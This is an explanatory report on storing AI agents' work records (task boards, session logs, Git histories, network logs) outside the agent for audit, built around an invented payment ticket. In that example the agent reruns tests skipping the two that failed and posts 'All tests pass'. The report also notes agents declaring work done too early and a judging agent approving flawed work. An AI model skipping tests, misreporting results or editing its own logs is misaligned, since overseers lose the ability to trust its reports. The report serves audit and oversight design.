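# Keeping an AI agent's work record outside the agent, for audit after the session ends

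## What is an agent's work record, and what does "outside the agent" mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can edit files, execute commands and call online services as well as write text. Its work record is the stored evidence of what people asked it to do, what it did and what it reported. Companies want this evidence because agents now work for long stretches with nobody watching each step. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes agents that work for hours, days or weeks, and mentions internal tests at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which a model wrote code for more than 30 hours.

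An audit uses evidence to establish afterwards what an agent did, whether it followed the rules and who was responsible. Interviewing the agent is a poor way to do this, because the same model, questioned the next day, has no trace of the run unless somebody gives it the record.

### How an agent runs

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's instruction with other text, such as a list of available tools and the rules on permissions, and sends the result to the model as a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds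 of times before the model returns a final message, such as "I added the file you asked for", and the loop stops.

That closing message is separate from the work, which consists of changed files and executed commands. The model generates the message at the end, and the loop stops when it arrives, whether or not the message is accurate.

The model also keeps nothing between calls. Codex's harness resends the conversation with every request, which can look like memory. The whole conversation has to fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in and produce in a single call. A session is one continuous run of an agent, from its first instruction to its end, and a long one can easily outgrow the window.

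Commands also need a computer to run on. Developers often provide a sandbox, which is an isolated and often temporary computing environment. GitHub, the code-hosting company, provides one for its Copilot cloud agent. Other agents work directly on a person's machine. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in the user's terminal, where it can run any command the user could, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

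### What disappears, and when

Some of the conversation is lost while the agent is still working. As the text approaches the limit of the window, the harness replaces the earlier conversation with something shorter, which is called compaction. Bolin explains that in early versions of Codex, the model wrote a summary as the replacement. Codex now receives a list of items from OpenAI's server, and one of them is encrypted, so a person can't read it to find out what the model retained. Claude Code's summaries preserve the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. That would be a serious loss for an auditor, since people tend to put the rules at the start. *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic's engineering account of its hosted agent service, adds that a harness can recover the removed messages only if it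 has stored them somewhere else.

A context reset is more drastic. The harness clears the context window and starts a new agent, which continues the job from a handoff file. Anthropic used resets with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as it approached what it treated as its context limit. Anthropic stopped using them when Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this. After a reset, the new agent can learn what happened earlier only from the handoff file and the project's files.

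The rest of the context window is also lost when the session ends. A new Claude Code session starts without the conversation history of earlier ones. Users can reopen an old session, but only because the harness wrote each message, tool call and result to a file on disk as it happened.

The sandbox may not last much longer. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes a tool that lets models run Python code in a temporary machine, which expires after 20 minutes without use. OpenAI then permanently discards the machine's data, and it advises customers to keep anything related to the tool on their own systems. Cloudflare, which sells sandboxes to developers, stops an idle one after ten minutes by default, and the next request starts a new one without the old files. A test report that an agent saves in such a sandbox can therefore be gone within half an hour.

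### Three kinds of record

Teams therefore keep the record in places that outlast the session, usually a task board, a session log and a change history. Each was developed for its own purpose, and none was originally meant to be a complete account of an agent's work.

A task board is an issue tracker or similar tool in which each task has a card with a status, an owner and comments. People use it to coordinate work by tracking who asked for what, who is responsible and how far along each task is. Linear is one popular board, and its documentation, *AI Agents*, says that the person assigned to an issue stays responsible for it after delegating it to an agent. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent for Linear is now generally available* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Someone assigns a Linear issue to Copilot, which opens a draft pull request (a proposed change for colleagues to review), posts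 progress updates to the issue's timeline and asks for a review when it has finished.

The session log is a time-ordered list of events: model calls, tool calls, results and approvals. Developers use it to resume interrupted work and to find out why something went wrong, and an auditor would use it to check the order of events. Anthropic's engineers call the log itself "the session" and separate it from the harness and the sandbox. In this report, "session" always means the run.

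The change history is the stored sequence of versions of the files the agent worked on. Most software teams keep it in Git, a program that saves each version as a commit, with an author, a time, a short message and the exact lines that changed. The change history also includes pull requests. It exists so that people can review and undo changes, and few records are better for seeing what changed in the files. But it covers only files, so a refund or a deployment (putting new software into live use) may leave no commit.

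Some vendors now link these records together. GitHub (2026) announced that the card in its issue tracker shows whether an agent's session is queued, working, waiting for review or completed, and that clicking the card opens the session log. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), each commit by the agent names Copilot as author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and includes a permanent link to the log. A reader can use this link to trace a suspicious line of code back to the session that produced it.

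### An invented example: ticket PAY-17

Later sections also use the following invented example. An online shop retries a failed card payment up to three times. The task board has a ticket, PAY-17, to raise the limit from three to five, and a person assigns it to an agent.

At 10:04 the agent edits the setting and commits the change. At 10:06 it runs the shop's 40 automated tests, and two fail. At 10:09 it runs the tests again with an option that skips the two that failed. The harness then prompts a person to approve the deployment, and the person approves it at 10:15. The agent deploys at 10:16. At 10:17 it closes the card with the comment "All tests pass".

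| Time | Event | Task board | Session log | Change history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10:04 | A person assigns the ticket | The request and the names | The request, as the agent received it | Nothing |
| 10:04 | The agent edits the setting | Nothing | The edit and its result | One changed line: 3 becomes 5 |
| 10:06 | Two of 40 tests fail | Nothing | The command and its output: 38 passed, 2 failed | Nothing |
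| 10:09 | The agent reruns the tests, skipping two | Nothing | The command with the skip option; 38 passed, 2 skipped | Nothing |
| 10:15 | A person approves | Nothing | The request for approval and the answer | Nothing |
| 10:16 | The agent deploys | Nothing | The command and its result | Nothing |
| 10:17 | The agent closes the card | "Done", with the comment "All tests pass" | The call that posted the comment | Nothing |

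The two failures appear only in the session log. The job looks routine on the card, which says it finished in 15 minutes with every test passing. The change history shows a correct one-line edit and no sign of a test.

Small differences in the setup would change where the evidence is recorded. If the agent had skipped the tests by editing the test files and committed that edit, the change history would contain it. If the person had approved the change on a pull request, the approval would be there too. An integration that posts progress updates to the card might have put the 10:06 failure on the board if the agent had mentioned it.

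That proviso matters because the comment on the card is a self-report, a part of the record that the agent wrote. The test output from 10:06 belongs to the observed record, which software other than the model writes as events happen. Both kinds can be stored together, as in the session log, which contains the test output and the text of the comment. "All tests pass" has some basis, since the 10:09 run had no failures, but the comment omits that the run covered only 38 tests and that the other two had failed three minutes earlier.

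The 10:15 approval was when a person could have held back the deployment, and the log entry only records that nobody did.

### Three meanings of "outside"

People who recommend keeping records "outside the agent" can mean quite different things by it, and the protection varies accordingly.

In the weakest sense, a record is outside the agent if it is outside the context window, so any file qualifies. Osmani describes harnesses that keep notes in a file such as progress.txt, so that the next session, which starts blank, can read what happened and continue. This works well for continuity. If the agent on PAY-17 had kept such a file in its sandbox, the notes would survive compaction and the end of the session, but they would be lost when the sandbox was deleted, and the agent could rewrite them until then.

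A stronger version puts the record outside both the sandbox and the running process, so that it survives if either fails. In the first design of Anthropic's hosted service, the log, the harness and the sandbox shared one container (a self-contained software environment). When a container failed, the log was lost, so Anthropic moved the log out. If a harness crashes now, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* confirms that the service stores the event history on its servers, where customers can retrieve all of it.

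A record that survives a crash may still not be safe from the agent. A card on Jira, Atlassian's task board, sits on a server outside the agent's sandbox. But agents in Jira can update fields, add comments and move issues from one status to another, as Atlassian's *Your Jira board just got a new kind of teammate* explains. They need those permissions to be useful on a board, but the same permissions let them control what they record on the card.

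In the strictest sense, a record is outside the agent if the agent cannot change or delete it. Security standards made this distinction long before language models. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the logging controls of NIST, the US standards agency, for companies that sell cloud services to the federal government. The basic control requires protecting audit information from unauthorized access, modification and deletion. One enhancement places the records on a physically different system from the one under audit, and others restrict who may manage the logging or limit some users to read-only access. NIST lists where records are kept and who can change them as separate controls, and an organization can satisfy one without the other.

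The harness writes Claude Code's local log but stores it where the agent can edit it. The log is better evidence than an agent's notes because the agent doesn't write it. But it is a plain text file on the user's own machine, and Anthropic acknowledges that only the operating system's file permissions protect it. The user can edit the file, and the agent can run any command that the user could. A permission rule, or the classifier that screens commands for risky actions, might stop the agent from tampering with the log, but the way the file is stored would not. Claude Code also deletes the log after 30 days by default.

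People may also be able to delete a record that the agent can't reach. GitHub lets users archive its cloud agent's sessions but not delete them, although they can delete sessions that ran on their own machines, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*. Customers of Anthropic's hosted service can either archive a session, which preserves its history, or permanently delete it along with its events, its sandbox and the files it produced, according to Anthropic's *Session operations*. An agent that obtained a customer's credentials could also archive or delete any session that had stopped running.

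On PAY-17, the card is outside the context window and the sandbox, but the agent had permission to write on it and wrote the one misleading sentence in the case there. The commit is on the company's Git server once the agent has pushed it, and whether the agent could later overwrite it depends on the company's rules for that repository. The session log's location matters most because the log is the only record of the two failures. If the harness ran on a laptop and saved the log under the agent's user account, the agent that skipped the tests could also have removed the lines about them. If the harness sent each event to a server for which the agent had no credentials, the lines from 10:06 would still be there at 10:17, whatever the agent wrote on the card.

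## Why do teams use task boards as the record?

Companies put task boards at the centre of agent work mostly because agents can now do more at once than a person can follow, and people already look at the board to see who is doing what. This has little to do with audit, and in the PAY-17 case the card contained the only misleading sentence.

OpenAI's Symphony is a well-documented case. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that let Codex write all of its project's code. Each engineer opened a few Codex sessions, gave each one a task, reviewed the output and guided the agent. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time. With more, they forgot which session was doing what and jumped between terminal windows to get stalled agents moving again.

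The team decided to stop supervising sessions and instead have agents take their work from the issue tracker. Symphony is an orchestrator, a program that starts, restarts and stops agents but does no coding itself. OpenAI released it in April 2026 as a written specification with a sample implementation. It encourages companies to build their own versions, so details will differ between installations.

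### A ticket's path through Symphony

Suppose the online shop ran PAY-17 through Symphony. Somebody files the ticket in Linear with the status Todo. Symphony checks the board every 30 seconds for tickets in an active status, which by default means Todo or In Progress. It skips any Todo ticket that depends on another open ticket. OpenAI's engineers used this to hold back an upgrade of React, a library for building web interfaces, until a migration to the build tool Vite was done.

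Symphony then creates a workspace for PAY-17, a folder reserved for that ticket. It builds the prompt from the ticket's text and the team's standing instructions in WORKFLOW.md. Codex starts work in the folder. Each time it finishes a turn (a run of the loop that ends in a final message), Symphony checks the ticket's status again and, if the ticket is still active, prompts the agent to continue. After 20 turns, Symphony starts a new session. If the agent crashes or produces no event for five minutes, Symphony tries again in the same folder.

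Eventually the agent opens a pull request and moves the card to a handoff status such as Human Review. That status isn't active by default, so Symphony stops the agent and leaves the folder in place. A person then reviews the result, which at OpenAI can include a video of the new feature working in the real product. If the reviewer accepts the change, the card goes to Merging, and the system merges the change into the main version of the code, resolving conflicts and retrying unreliable checks.

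Teams can choose other active statuses. OpenSymphony, a separate implementation, also counts Human Review, Merging and Rework as active, so an agent may still be working on a card that appears to be waiting for a person.

### The 500% figure

Some teams at OpenAI merged 500% more pull requests in their first three weeks with Symphony, a sixfold increase according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck*.

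The figure counts pull requests, though, and a pull request can be a one-line fix or a large migration. Kotliarskyi and colleagues don't give the starting level, the number of teams or the results of the teams that gained less. They also don't report how many merged changes contained faults or how many the teams later reversed. One ticket can produce several pull requests, so the count can grow faster than the amount of finished work. Tickets that require only an investigation add nothing to the count, however useful the findings.

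Once a change took almost no human effort, engineers also began to file tickets for speculative ideas and keep only the results that looked promising. Some of the additional changes may be ones nobody would have bothered to make before, which may be a real benefit but isn't the same as doing the old work six times as fast.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI releases Symphony to automate Codex work through Linear*, OpenAI had built agent-friendly repositories, automated tests and guardrails before it deployed Symphony, so a company without them may not get the same result.

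An auditor should also ask whether reviewers had enough time for the extra work. If the same people spend the same hours reviewing six times as many pull requests, each one gets a sixth of the time. OpenAI hasn't published how much time reviewers spent, or whether the cards matched what the agents had done. The figure is decent evidence that some teams produced much more, but it doesn't show how good their records were.

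### Who writes on the card

The specification describes Symphony as a "scheduler/runner and tracker reader". It selects which tickets to start and schedules retries. The coding agent typically writes the ticket comments, links the pull requests and changes the ticket's status.

When PAY-17 moves from In Progress to Human Review, the tracker's software records the time of the move, so the time is an observed fact. The judgement that the work is ready for review is the agent's own, as it is in the comment "All tests pass". Readers can easily mistake that judgement for something the system observed.

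Symphony can give the agent a tool that passes queries and changes to Linear. Symphony supplies the access token, so the agent never sees it and can't leak it. But the tool accepts any request, so unless the company restricts what the token can do, the agent on PAY-17 could edit other tickets too.

People also write on cards, and an auditor can easily misjudge how much of that the agent read. The specification's prompt can include the ticket's title, description, priority, labels and dependencies, but it has no field for comments. Suppose a colleague had written "Don't deploy if any test fails" on PAY-17 at 10:05. The card would show that instruction just above the agent's closing comment, whether or not the agent had seen it. To tell whether the agent ignored the instruction or never saw it, the auditor would need a log showing whether the agent fetched the comments.

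The standing instructions pose a similar but milder problem. WORKFLOW.md belongs in the project's repository, so Git preserves each committed version of the rules, which is much better than leaving them scattered across engineers' chat windows. But Symphony doesn't have to restart running sessions when somebody edits the file, and if the new version is invalid, it keeps using the last valid one. So the version in Git at 10:04 may differ from the one the agent received.

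At least one developer has moved some of the writing away from the agent. In *Symphony*, a modified copy of OpenAI's repository, the GitHub user logicalicy describes a version in which the orchestrator posts audit comments and changes the statuses. It also logs human overrides separately from the agents' transitions. More of the card therefore belongs to the observed record. But the orchestrator chooses the next status based on the agent's verdict, so the agent still strongly influences whether the card is marked as finished.

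### What remains when the ticket is finished

Symphony keeps its state in memory, including the tickets it is running, the retries it has scheduled, the errors that caused those retries, and running totals of the text processed. It needs no database. After a restart, it reads the tracker and the folders on disk to work out what to start again.

The design is simple and robust, but Symphony keeps the retry history only in memory. If PAY-17 had needed three attempts and the service had then restarted, neither Symphony nor the card would necessarily show that the first two had failed. An auditor would learn of the failures only if a log had recorded them or the agent had mentioned them.

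The workspace folder outlasts a session because Symphony reuses it for every attempt at the same ticket and keeps it after a successful run. Once the ticket reaches a finished status, such as Done, Cancelled or Duplicate, Symphony deletes the folder at the next check of the board if an agent is still running on the ticket, or otherwise when the service next starts. Anything the agent didn't commit or upload is deleted too, such as a test report or a script it wrote, used once and never mentioned.

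A team can set a script to run before the deletion, for example to copy the folder to an archive. If the script fails or exceeds the default one-minute limit, Symphony logs the failure and deletes the folder anyway. That's reasonable for cleanup, but a company relying on the script to preserve evidence would want Symphony to keep the folder if the script failed.

Logs are the remaining possibility. The specification requires structured logs that identify the ticket and the session, but whoever builds the system decides where to store them. It also advises against logging large raw payloads unless necessary. If a log's destination fails, Symphony should show a warning and continue running where possible, so agents can keep working while part of the record is missing.

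Once PAY-17 is finished and the folder is gone, an auditor has the card, the pull request and any logs the company stored separately. The pull request may be the best of these for checking the tests, if the company's own servers reran them and attached the results. An investigation that changed no code may have no pull request, which leaves the auditor with the agent's written findings on the card and perhaps a log of how it reached them.

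### Progress files and commits

Teams kept records for agents in plain files before Symphony. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, compares a long agent project to engineers working in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The record was meant for the next agent on the project.

Anthropic's engineers saw two kinds of failure when they asked Claude to build complete web applications, such as a copy of the claude.ai website. Often the agent attempted too much at once and ran out of context partway through. In the next session, it found a half-built, undocumented feature and spent much of its time guessing what had happened. Later in a project, the agent sometimes started a new session, saw that a lot was already working and declared the job done.

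Anthropic's solution was to have the first session prepare records for all the others. For the claude.ai copy, that session listed more than 200 features, each with test steps and a flag initially set to failing. It also created a progress file, a script for setting up the environment and a first Git commit. Each later session worked on one feature and left an update. According to a summary by ZenML, a machine-learning tools company, Anthropic also told these sessions to commit their work with descriptive messages and use Git to undo bad changes.

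The feature list works like a task board in a file, with a row for each task and a status for each row. It defines what counts as finished before work starts, which makes it harder for an agent to lower the standard later. But the agent has to be able to change the statuses, so it can change the rest of the list too. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to improperly alter or delete entries in JSON than in ordinary formatted text. Osmani notes that the prompt also told the agent that removing or editing tests was unacceptable. These measures make tampering less likely but don't prevent it. If the agent commits an altered list, the change history shows which entries it removed.

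Mishra-Sharma (2026) applied the method to physics in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*. Over a few days, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Its progress file was a kind of lab notebook. Mishra-Sharma recommends recording failed approaches in such a file, along with why they failed, so that later sessions don't repeat them. These notes also help auditors, because a finished pull request often doesn't show what the agent tried first.

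Mishra-Sharma also recommends telling the agent to run the tests before every commit, and to commit and push after each meaningful unit of work. Pushing copies the commits to a server, so they survive if the computer running the agent becomes unavailable. Mishra-Sharma could follow the project on a phone, and learned a surprising amount of physics from the commit log, which Mishra-Sharma compares to lab notes.

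A readable log can still make the work look better than it is. For a while, the agent tested its program at only one set of physical parameters, so every commit in that period could have passed every test even if the program was wrong for almost all other parameters. The 10:09 test run on PAY-17 has the same weakness on a smaller scale.

### A board in a local database

Some developers have built boards specifically for agents. Nous Research's *Kanban* documents a board for the company's Hermes agents. Each task is a row in a SQLite database, a single file on the user's computer. A program called the dispatcher checks for ready tasks every 60 seconds and starts an agent for each one. Steve Yegge's Beads, another tracker for agents, stores its tasks with the project instead of on a vendor's website.

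Nous Research contrasts the board with a simpler method, in which one agent calls another and waits for the answer. With a direct call, the record disappears when the harness compacts the calling agent's context. On the board, each handoff remains as a row. The documentation includes a command that permanently deletes a whole board, so Nous Research's claim that rows are kept "forever" is too strong.

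In Hermes, unlike in Symphony, each new worker reads the card's entire comment thread when it starts. An auditor can therefore assume that an agent received any comment posted before its run began, but not one posted during the run. The colleague's 10:05 warning on PAY-17 would still have come a minute too late for the worker to read at startup.

By default, Hermes gives each task a temporary workspace and deletes it when the task is complete. Before then, the agent can declare files as deliverables, which Hermes copies into permanent storage. If a declared file is missing, the card stays open until the agent corrects the mistake. This preserves more than Symphony's default does, but the agent largely decides which files to declare. On PAY-17, the report of the two failed tests would have been kept only if the agent had declared it.

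The database is also within the agent's reach, like Claude Code's local log. Workers run under the user's account, and Nous Research warns that its safeguards don't protect against direct writes to the database.

### Why a board as well as files

A progress file and a good commit log can be enough to continue a project across dozens of sessions, and they take almost no effort to keep. They suit one researcher following one agent. Boards become more useful as more people join, because many of them will never open the repository. At OpenAI, a product manager and a designer can file feature requests in Symphony and get back material to review, without handling any code. One engineer made three significant changes from the Linear app on a phone with poor Wi-Fi.

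A record is also more reliable when people read it, at least for mistakes they can recognise. If PAY-17 is marked Done but customers' cards still fail after three attempts, somebody in customer support may notice and comment on it. Errors in a log that nobody opens can stay there for years. Customer support wouldn't catch mistakes that have no visible results, though, such as the agent skipping two tests.

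A card can also outlast many sessions. PAY-17 might need a first attempt, a retry after a crash and another session after a reviewer asks for changes. Each session has its own log, and the work may produce several pull requests in different repositories, but the ticket number connects them. Symphony names the workspace after the ticket and includes the number in its logs, so an auditor can start from the card and find the sessions that worked on it, if the logs still exist.

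The board also survives a crash, so Symphony uses it for recovery as well as record-keeping. A restarted orchestrator reads the same status that people see, and if PAY-17 is in progress, it puts an agent back on it. Moving the card to another status can stop a run. Because a wrong status starts or stops the wrong work, a team has a strong daily incentive to keep the board accurate, which it wouldn't have with an audit spreadsheet.

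Boards also preserve the reason for the work. A commit shows that the retry limit went from three to five, while the ticket can show who wanted the change, what they expected from it and which alternatives people discussed. But a ticket doesn't prove that a person asked for the work. Symphony's agents file new tickets when they notice improvements outside their current task, and other agents pick up many of these tickets, so an auditor has to check who created each one.

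### When the status is wrong

A board shows a task's status, but an auditor needs to know what the agent did. A card can be up to date, widely read and wrong, as the one for PAY-17 is. Osmani argues that teams should invest in an append-only event log, and that a team that can't reconstruct the last 24 hours from durable storage has little more than a long-running script that calls a model.

The objection is right about what a card can prove, but it's a weaker argument against using boards, because a team can make a card's status depend on evidence the agent didn't write. Hermes has an optional feature for this, which Nous Research calls a completion contract. The user ties a card to a GitHub repository. When the agent tries to complete the card, Hermes gets the list of required checks from GitHub and reads their results for the exact version of the code in the pull request. If a required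 check has failed, is missing or hasn't finished, the card stays open. Hermes also stores the code version and check identifiers so an auditor can look them up later.

Requiring all 40 tests on GitHub would probably have caught the shop's problem on PAY-17. GitHub would have run them without the agent's skip option, the same two tests would have failed again, and the card would have stayed open. The agent could still have got around this by committing a change to the tests, but a reviewer could have seen that change in the pull request.

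The contract applies only if somebody declares it, and it can't work in a repository with no required checks. It also captures the results at one moment, so a check that fails an hour later doesn't reopen the card. Most importantly, it can't catch errors that the tests miss. Mishra-Sharma's program would have satisfied such a contract while its tests covered only a single set of parameters.

When no automatic test exists, a team can have a second agent judge the work. In later experiments at Anthropic, the two agents agreed on criteria for finished work before the first one wrote any code, including 27 for one stage of a project. The second agent then checked the criteria by clicking through the running application. This took several rounds of adjustment to become useful. In early runs, the judging agent found real problems, concluded that they weren't serious and approved the work anyway.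 Anthropic's engineer discovered this by reading the agent's logs, but an auditor who saw only the approval on a card would have missed it.

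## What does a session log hold that a board does not?

A session log shows how a task reached the status on its card. For PAY-17, the two failed tests appear only in the log. But the log has to be fairly complete to show this, and that depends on which software writes it and how the company has set that software up.

### How Managed Agents keeps its log

Anthropic launched Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, in April 2026. Customers choose the model, instructions and tools, and Anthropic runs the harness.

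The first design kept the log, harness and sandbox in one container, so it lost the log whenever the container failed. This design was simple to build and let the agent edit files directly, but it made a container that stopped responding hard to diagnose. A harness bug, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same in the live event stream that engineers could watch. To tell them apart, somebody had to open a command line inside the container, which often held user data too, so in practice Anthropic could hardly debug the service.

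The second design separates the three parts. The harness now runs outside the sandbox and treats it like any other tool: it sends the sandbox a tool name and an input, and gets a piece of text back. If the sandbox dies, the harness passes the failure to the model as an error, and the model can decide to try again in a new one. The log sits outside both, and the harness uses four calls to work with it:

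- **emitEvent** adds an event to a session's log. The harness makes this call throughout the run.
- **wake** starts a new harness for a session after the old one has crashed.
- **getSession** gives the new harness the event log.
- **getEvents** returns a chosen stretch of the log, such as the events just before a particular action.

If the harness working on PAY-17 had crashed at 10:08, the output of the 10:06 test run would already have been in the log. A new harness could have fetched it, and the model would have continued with the two failures in its context. In the first design, a crash of the shared container would have destroyed the output, and a fresh attempt might have left no sign that any test had failed.

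The getEvents call helps with compaction. *Claude for long-horizon tasks* (Martin, 2026), the write-up of a talk by one of the service's engineers, gives an example very close to PAY-17. A tool result records a failed test, but the summary that replaces it in the context window mentions only that the tests ran. The harness can retrieve the original result from the log, but until it does, the agent may keep working from the incomplete summary.

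Anthropic's engineers chose this design mainly so that sessions would survive crashes and models could access old context, rather than for audit. The median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, because the harness no longer waits for a container to start. Two months after the launch, Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) also promoted the log as a way to reconstruct a whole run.

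The same design makes the log useful for audit, because a new harness and an auditor both need an ordered history that survives the old process. Resuming agents from the log also gives Anthropic some practical testing of it. If important events were missing, resumed agents would probably make mistakes, and somebody might notice.

Stored sessions can also help correct an agent's own notes. In one of Martin's examples, Claude saved a wrong note about its location while playing Pokémon, then fell through a trapdoor in all five runs that used the note. A separate process compared the notes with earlier sessions and fixed the error, and the agent then avoided the trap. Martin treats this as an anecdote, but it illustrates why the notes shouldn't be the only record.

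### What the events contain

Recovery and audit don't need exactly the same information, as the individual events show. According to Anthropic's *Events*, a tool call includes the tool's name and full input, so the skip option on PAY-17 would be there. The result includes the call's identifier, so an auditor can match each set of test results to the right command. A call can also include the outcome of the permission check (allow, ask or deny).

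The approval event contains less information. It has the answer, the identifier of the tool call and an optional explanation for a refusal, but no field for who gave the answer. The answer may not have come from a person. Anthropic's *Session event stream* includes a sample program that approves every pending call. On PAY-17, an "allow" at 10:15 would show that the shop's software sent an approval, but the shop would need its own record to show that a particular employee read the request first.

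Compaction adds only a timestamped marker to the log. Suppose the original instructions for PAY-17 included the rule "Don't deploy if any test fails", and the harness compacted the conversation before 10:16. The log would contain the rule and the marker, but not the summary. An auditor could tell from these events that the agent received the rule, but not whether the rule was still in the context window when the agent deployed.

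The events that mark the model's thinking similarly indicate that the model was working on something but contain none of the text. According to Anthropic's *Inspect sessions and track usage*, the web console does include thinking in its transcript of a session, although only developers and administrators can open it. So an auditor who uses the console may see thinking that an auditor who downloads the same session's events does not.

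Some entries are also easy to misread. Each event's timestamp shows when the service finished processing it, and a message can wait in a queue before that. If a person interrupts the agent, the log gives the same reason for the turn ending as it does when the agent finishes normally, so the auditor has to look for the separate interrupt event to tell the two apart.

A web link can open a session in the console at a specific event, so a reviewer could paste a link to the 10:06 failure directly below "All tests pass" on the board's PAY-17 card.

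### Three places to record a deployment

The deployment at 10:16 passes through several pieces of software, and each could record a different part of it. The harness can record the request the model generated. Software at the edge of the sandbox can record what left the machine. The deployment service can record what took effect.

The harness is the best place to record the order of the work. It can record that the agent ran the tests, ran them again with two skipped, asked for approval and then deployed. But for anything inside the sandbox, it depends on the text that comes back. If the deployment command starts a script that contacts four servers and prints "Deployed", the log may contain only the command and that word.

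Sometimes the text comes from outside the sandbox. Managed Agents lets customers define custom tools, which run on the customers' own systems. If the shop had made deployment a custom tool, the log would contain whatever result the shop's system sent back, rather than something the agent wrote. Anthropic still wouldn't have observed the deployment.

NVIDIA's OpenShell records activity at **the network boundary**. It runs agents in sandboxes, and a separate program called the supervisor checks their connections against a policy. The sample entries in NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* show the time, the program that made the connection, the destination, and whether the supervisor allowed it. When the supervisor inspects web traffic, it also records the type of request and the address. On PAY-17, these entries could reveal all four servers, including any missing from the script's output.

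The supervisor keeps its log files in its own filesystem, separate from the agent's. That makes them harder for the agent to alter than a log on a developer's laptop, but a reader would still need a way to detect alterations.

A network log misses work that never leaves the sandbox. If the 40 tests run locally, neither test run appears in it. OpenShell records some process launches, but in a different log that the company has to collect separately. The network log also misses traffic that takes another route. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) makes the point that a gateway, which sits between applications and the models or tools they call, can record only what passes through it. A company therefore still needs the harness to record local steps.

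The boundary also can't establish that a request worked. OpenShell gives each web request it inspects an identifier so that an auditor can connect the entries about it, but NVIDIA's *OCSF JSON Export* warns that the identifier doesn't prove that anything happened at the other end. The same problem arises with NVIDIA's own gateway, the server that manages the sandboxes. If a user disconnects before a command finishes, OpenShell records the outcome as unknown, because the change may still have gone through.

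**The deployment service** is closest to the effect, so its log could show which version went live, when, and under which account. But an attempt that the sandbox blocked would never reach the service, and it probably wouldn't have any information about the skipped tests. If the agent and the shop's engineers shared an account, the agent's deployment would also look like one of theirs. Service logs can have gaps too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a 2025 finding that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit log omitted some file accesses.

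Here is how the three logs might look if the deployment had gone differently:

| What happened at 10:16 | Harness | Network boundary | Deployment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployment succeeds | The command and "Deployed" | An allowed connection | The new version, live |
| The sandbox blocks the connection | The command and an error | A denied connection and the reason | Nothing |
| The service deploys, but its reply gets lost | The command and a timeout | An allowed connection | The new version, live |
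| The service accepts the request, but the deployment fails later | The command and "Request accepted" | An allowed connection | A failed deployment |

The lost reply is the most troublesome case. The agent sees a timeout, so it might honestly report on the card that the deployment failed while customers are already using the new version. It might also try again and deploy twice. An auditor with only the harness log would probably also conclude that the deployment failed. For an action like this, a company should keep both the harness log and the service's record, and use the boundary log to look for connections that neither explains.

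Trace identifiers help combine the logs. They are shared labels that programs pass along to link entries about the same operation. OpenShell accepts these identifiers from software inside the sandbox, but marks the link as untrusted and keeps its own trace separate. Otherwise, the agent could attach its activity to an unrelated request.

### When the boundary log has holes

A company also has to check that the log is still there. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to audit what an AI coding agent* promotes OpenShell as recording every outbound connection attempt and retaining the log for review after the session. But according to NVIDIA's technical documentation, *Accessing Logs*, the gateway keeps up to 2,000 recent lines per sandbox in memory and loses them when it restarts or somebody deletes the sandbox. The supervisor also writes log files, but on common container systems these are in temporary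 storage.

Entries can go missing during a session as well. The supervisor's console output has a queue of 1,024 lines. When it fills, NVIDIA's software drops new lines so that logging doesn't delay enforcement, so an auditor can't treat a missing entry as proof that no connection took place. NVIDIA acknowledges that neither the local files nor the gateway's stream guarantees a complete history, and it advises companies to send the logs to external storage.

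### OpenTelemetry's common vocabulary

Companies that use agents from several vendors have another problem, because each vendor names events differently. When a turn finishes, for instance, an OpenAI session emits "agent.session.turn.completed", while an Anthropic session emits an event indicating that the session is idle. InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Managed Agents to Simplify AI Agent Deployment* quotes startup founder Weilun Chen, who complained that Anthropic's format would lock customers in and called for an open standard.

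The closest thing to one comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that many companies use to monitor software. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. For PAY-17, one span could cover the agent's whole run, with smaller spans inside it for the edit, the two test runs and the deployment.

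The conventions require the type of operation and the model's provider. They also call for the agent's name, identifier and version, and a conversation identifier, when these are available. They recommend token counts. The instructions and messages are opt-in because they often contain personal or confidential data. The conventions also include fields for a tool call's arguments and result, according to documentation from Honeycomb, a monitoring software company.

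Leaving out the content protects privacy, but it can make the record misleading. Suppose the shop exported only the name, time and success or failure of each tool call. The 10:06 test run would appear as a failure and the 10:09 run as a success, just as if the agent had found a bug and fixed it. A careful auditor might notice that the agent didn't edit anything between the two runs, but would need to see the 10:09 command to learn that the agent had skipped the failing tests.

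The conventions aren't finished, either. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang, they were still marked "Development" and had no official release as of August 21. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, starting with a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. OpenTelemetry also dropped an earlier approach that recorded each message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events to search easily. An auditor who searches old and new logs for the same field name could therefore miss some sessions. Storing the version of the conventions with each log would help.

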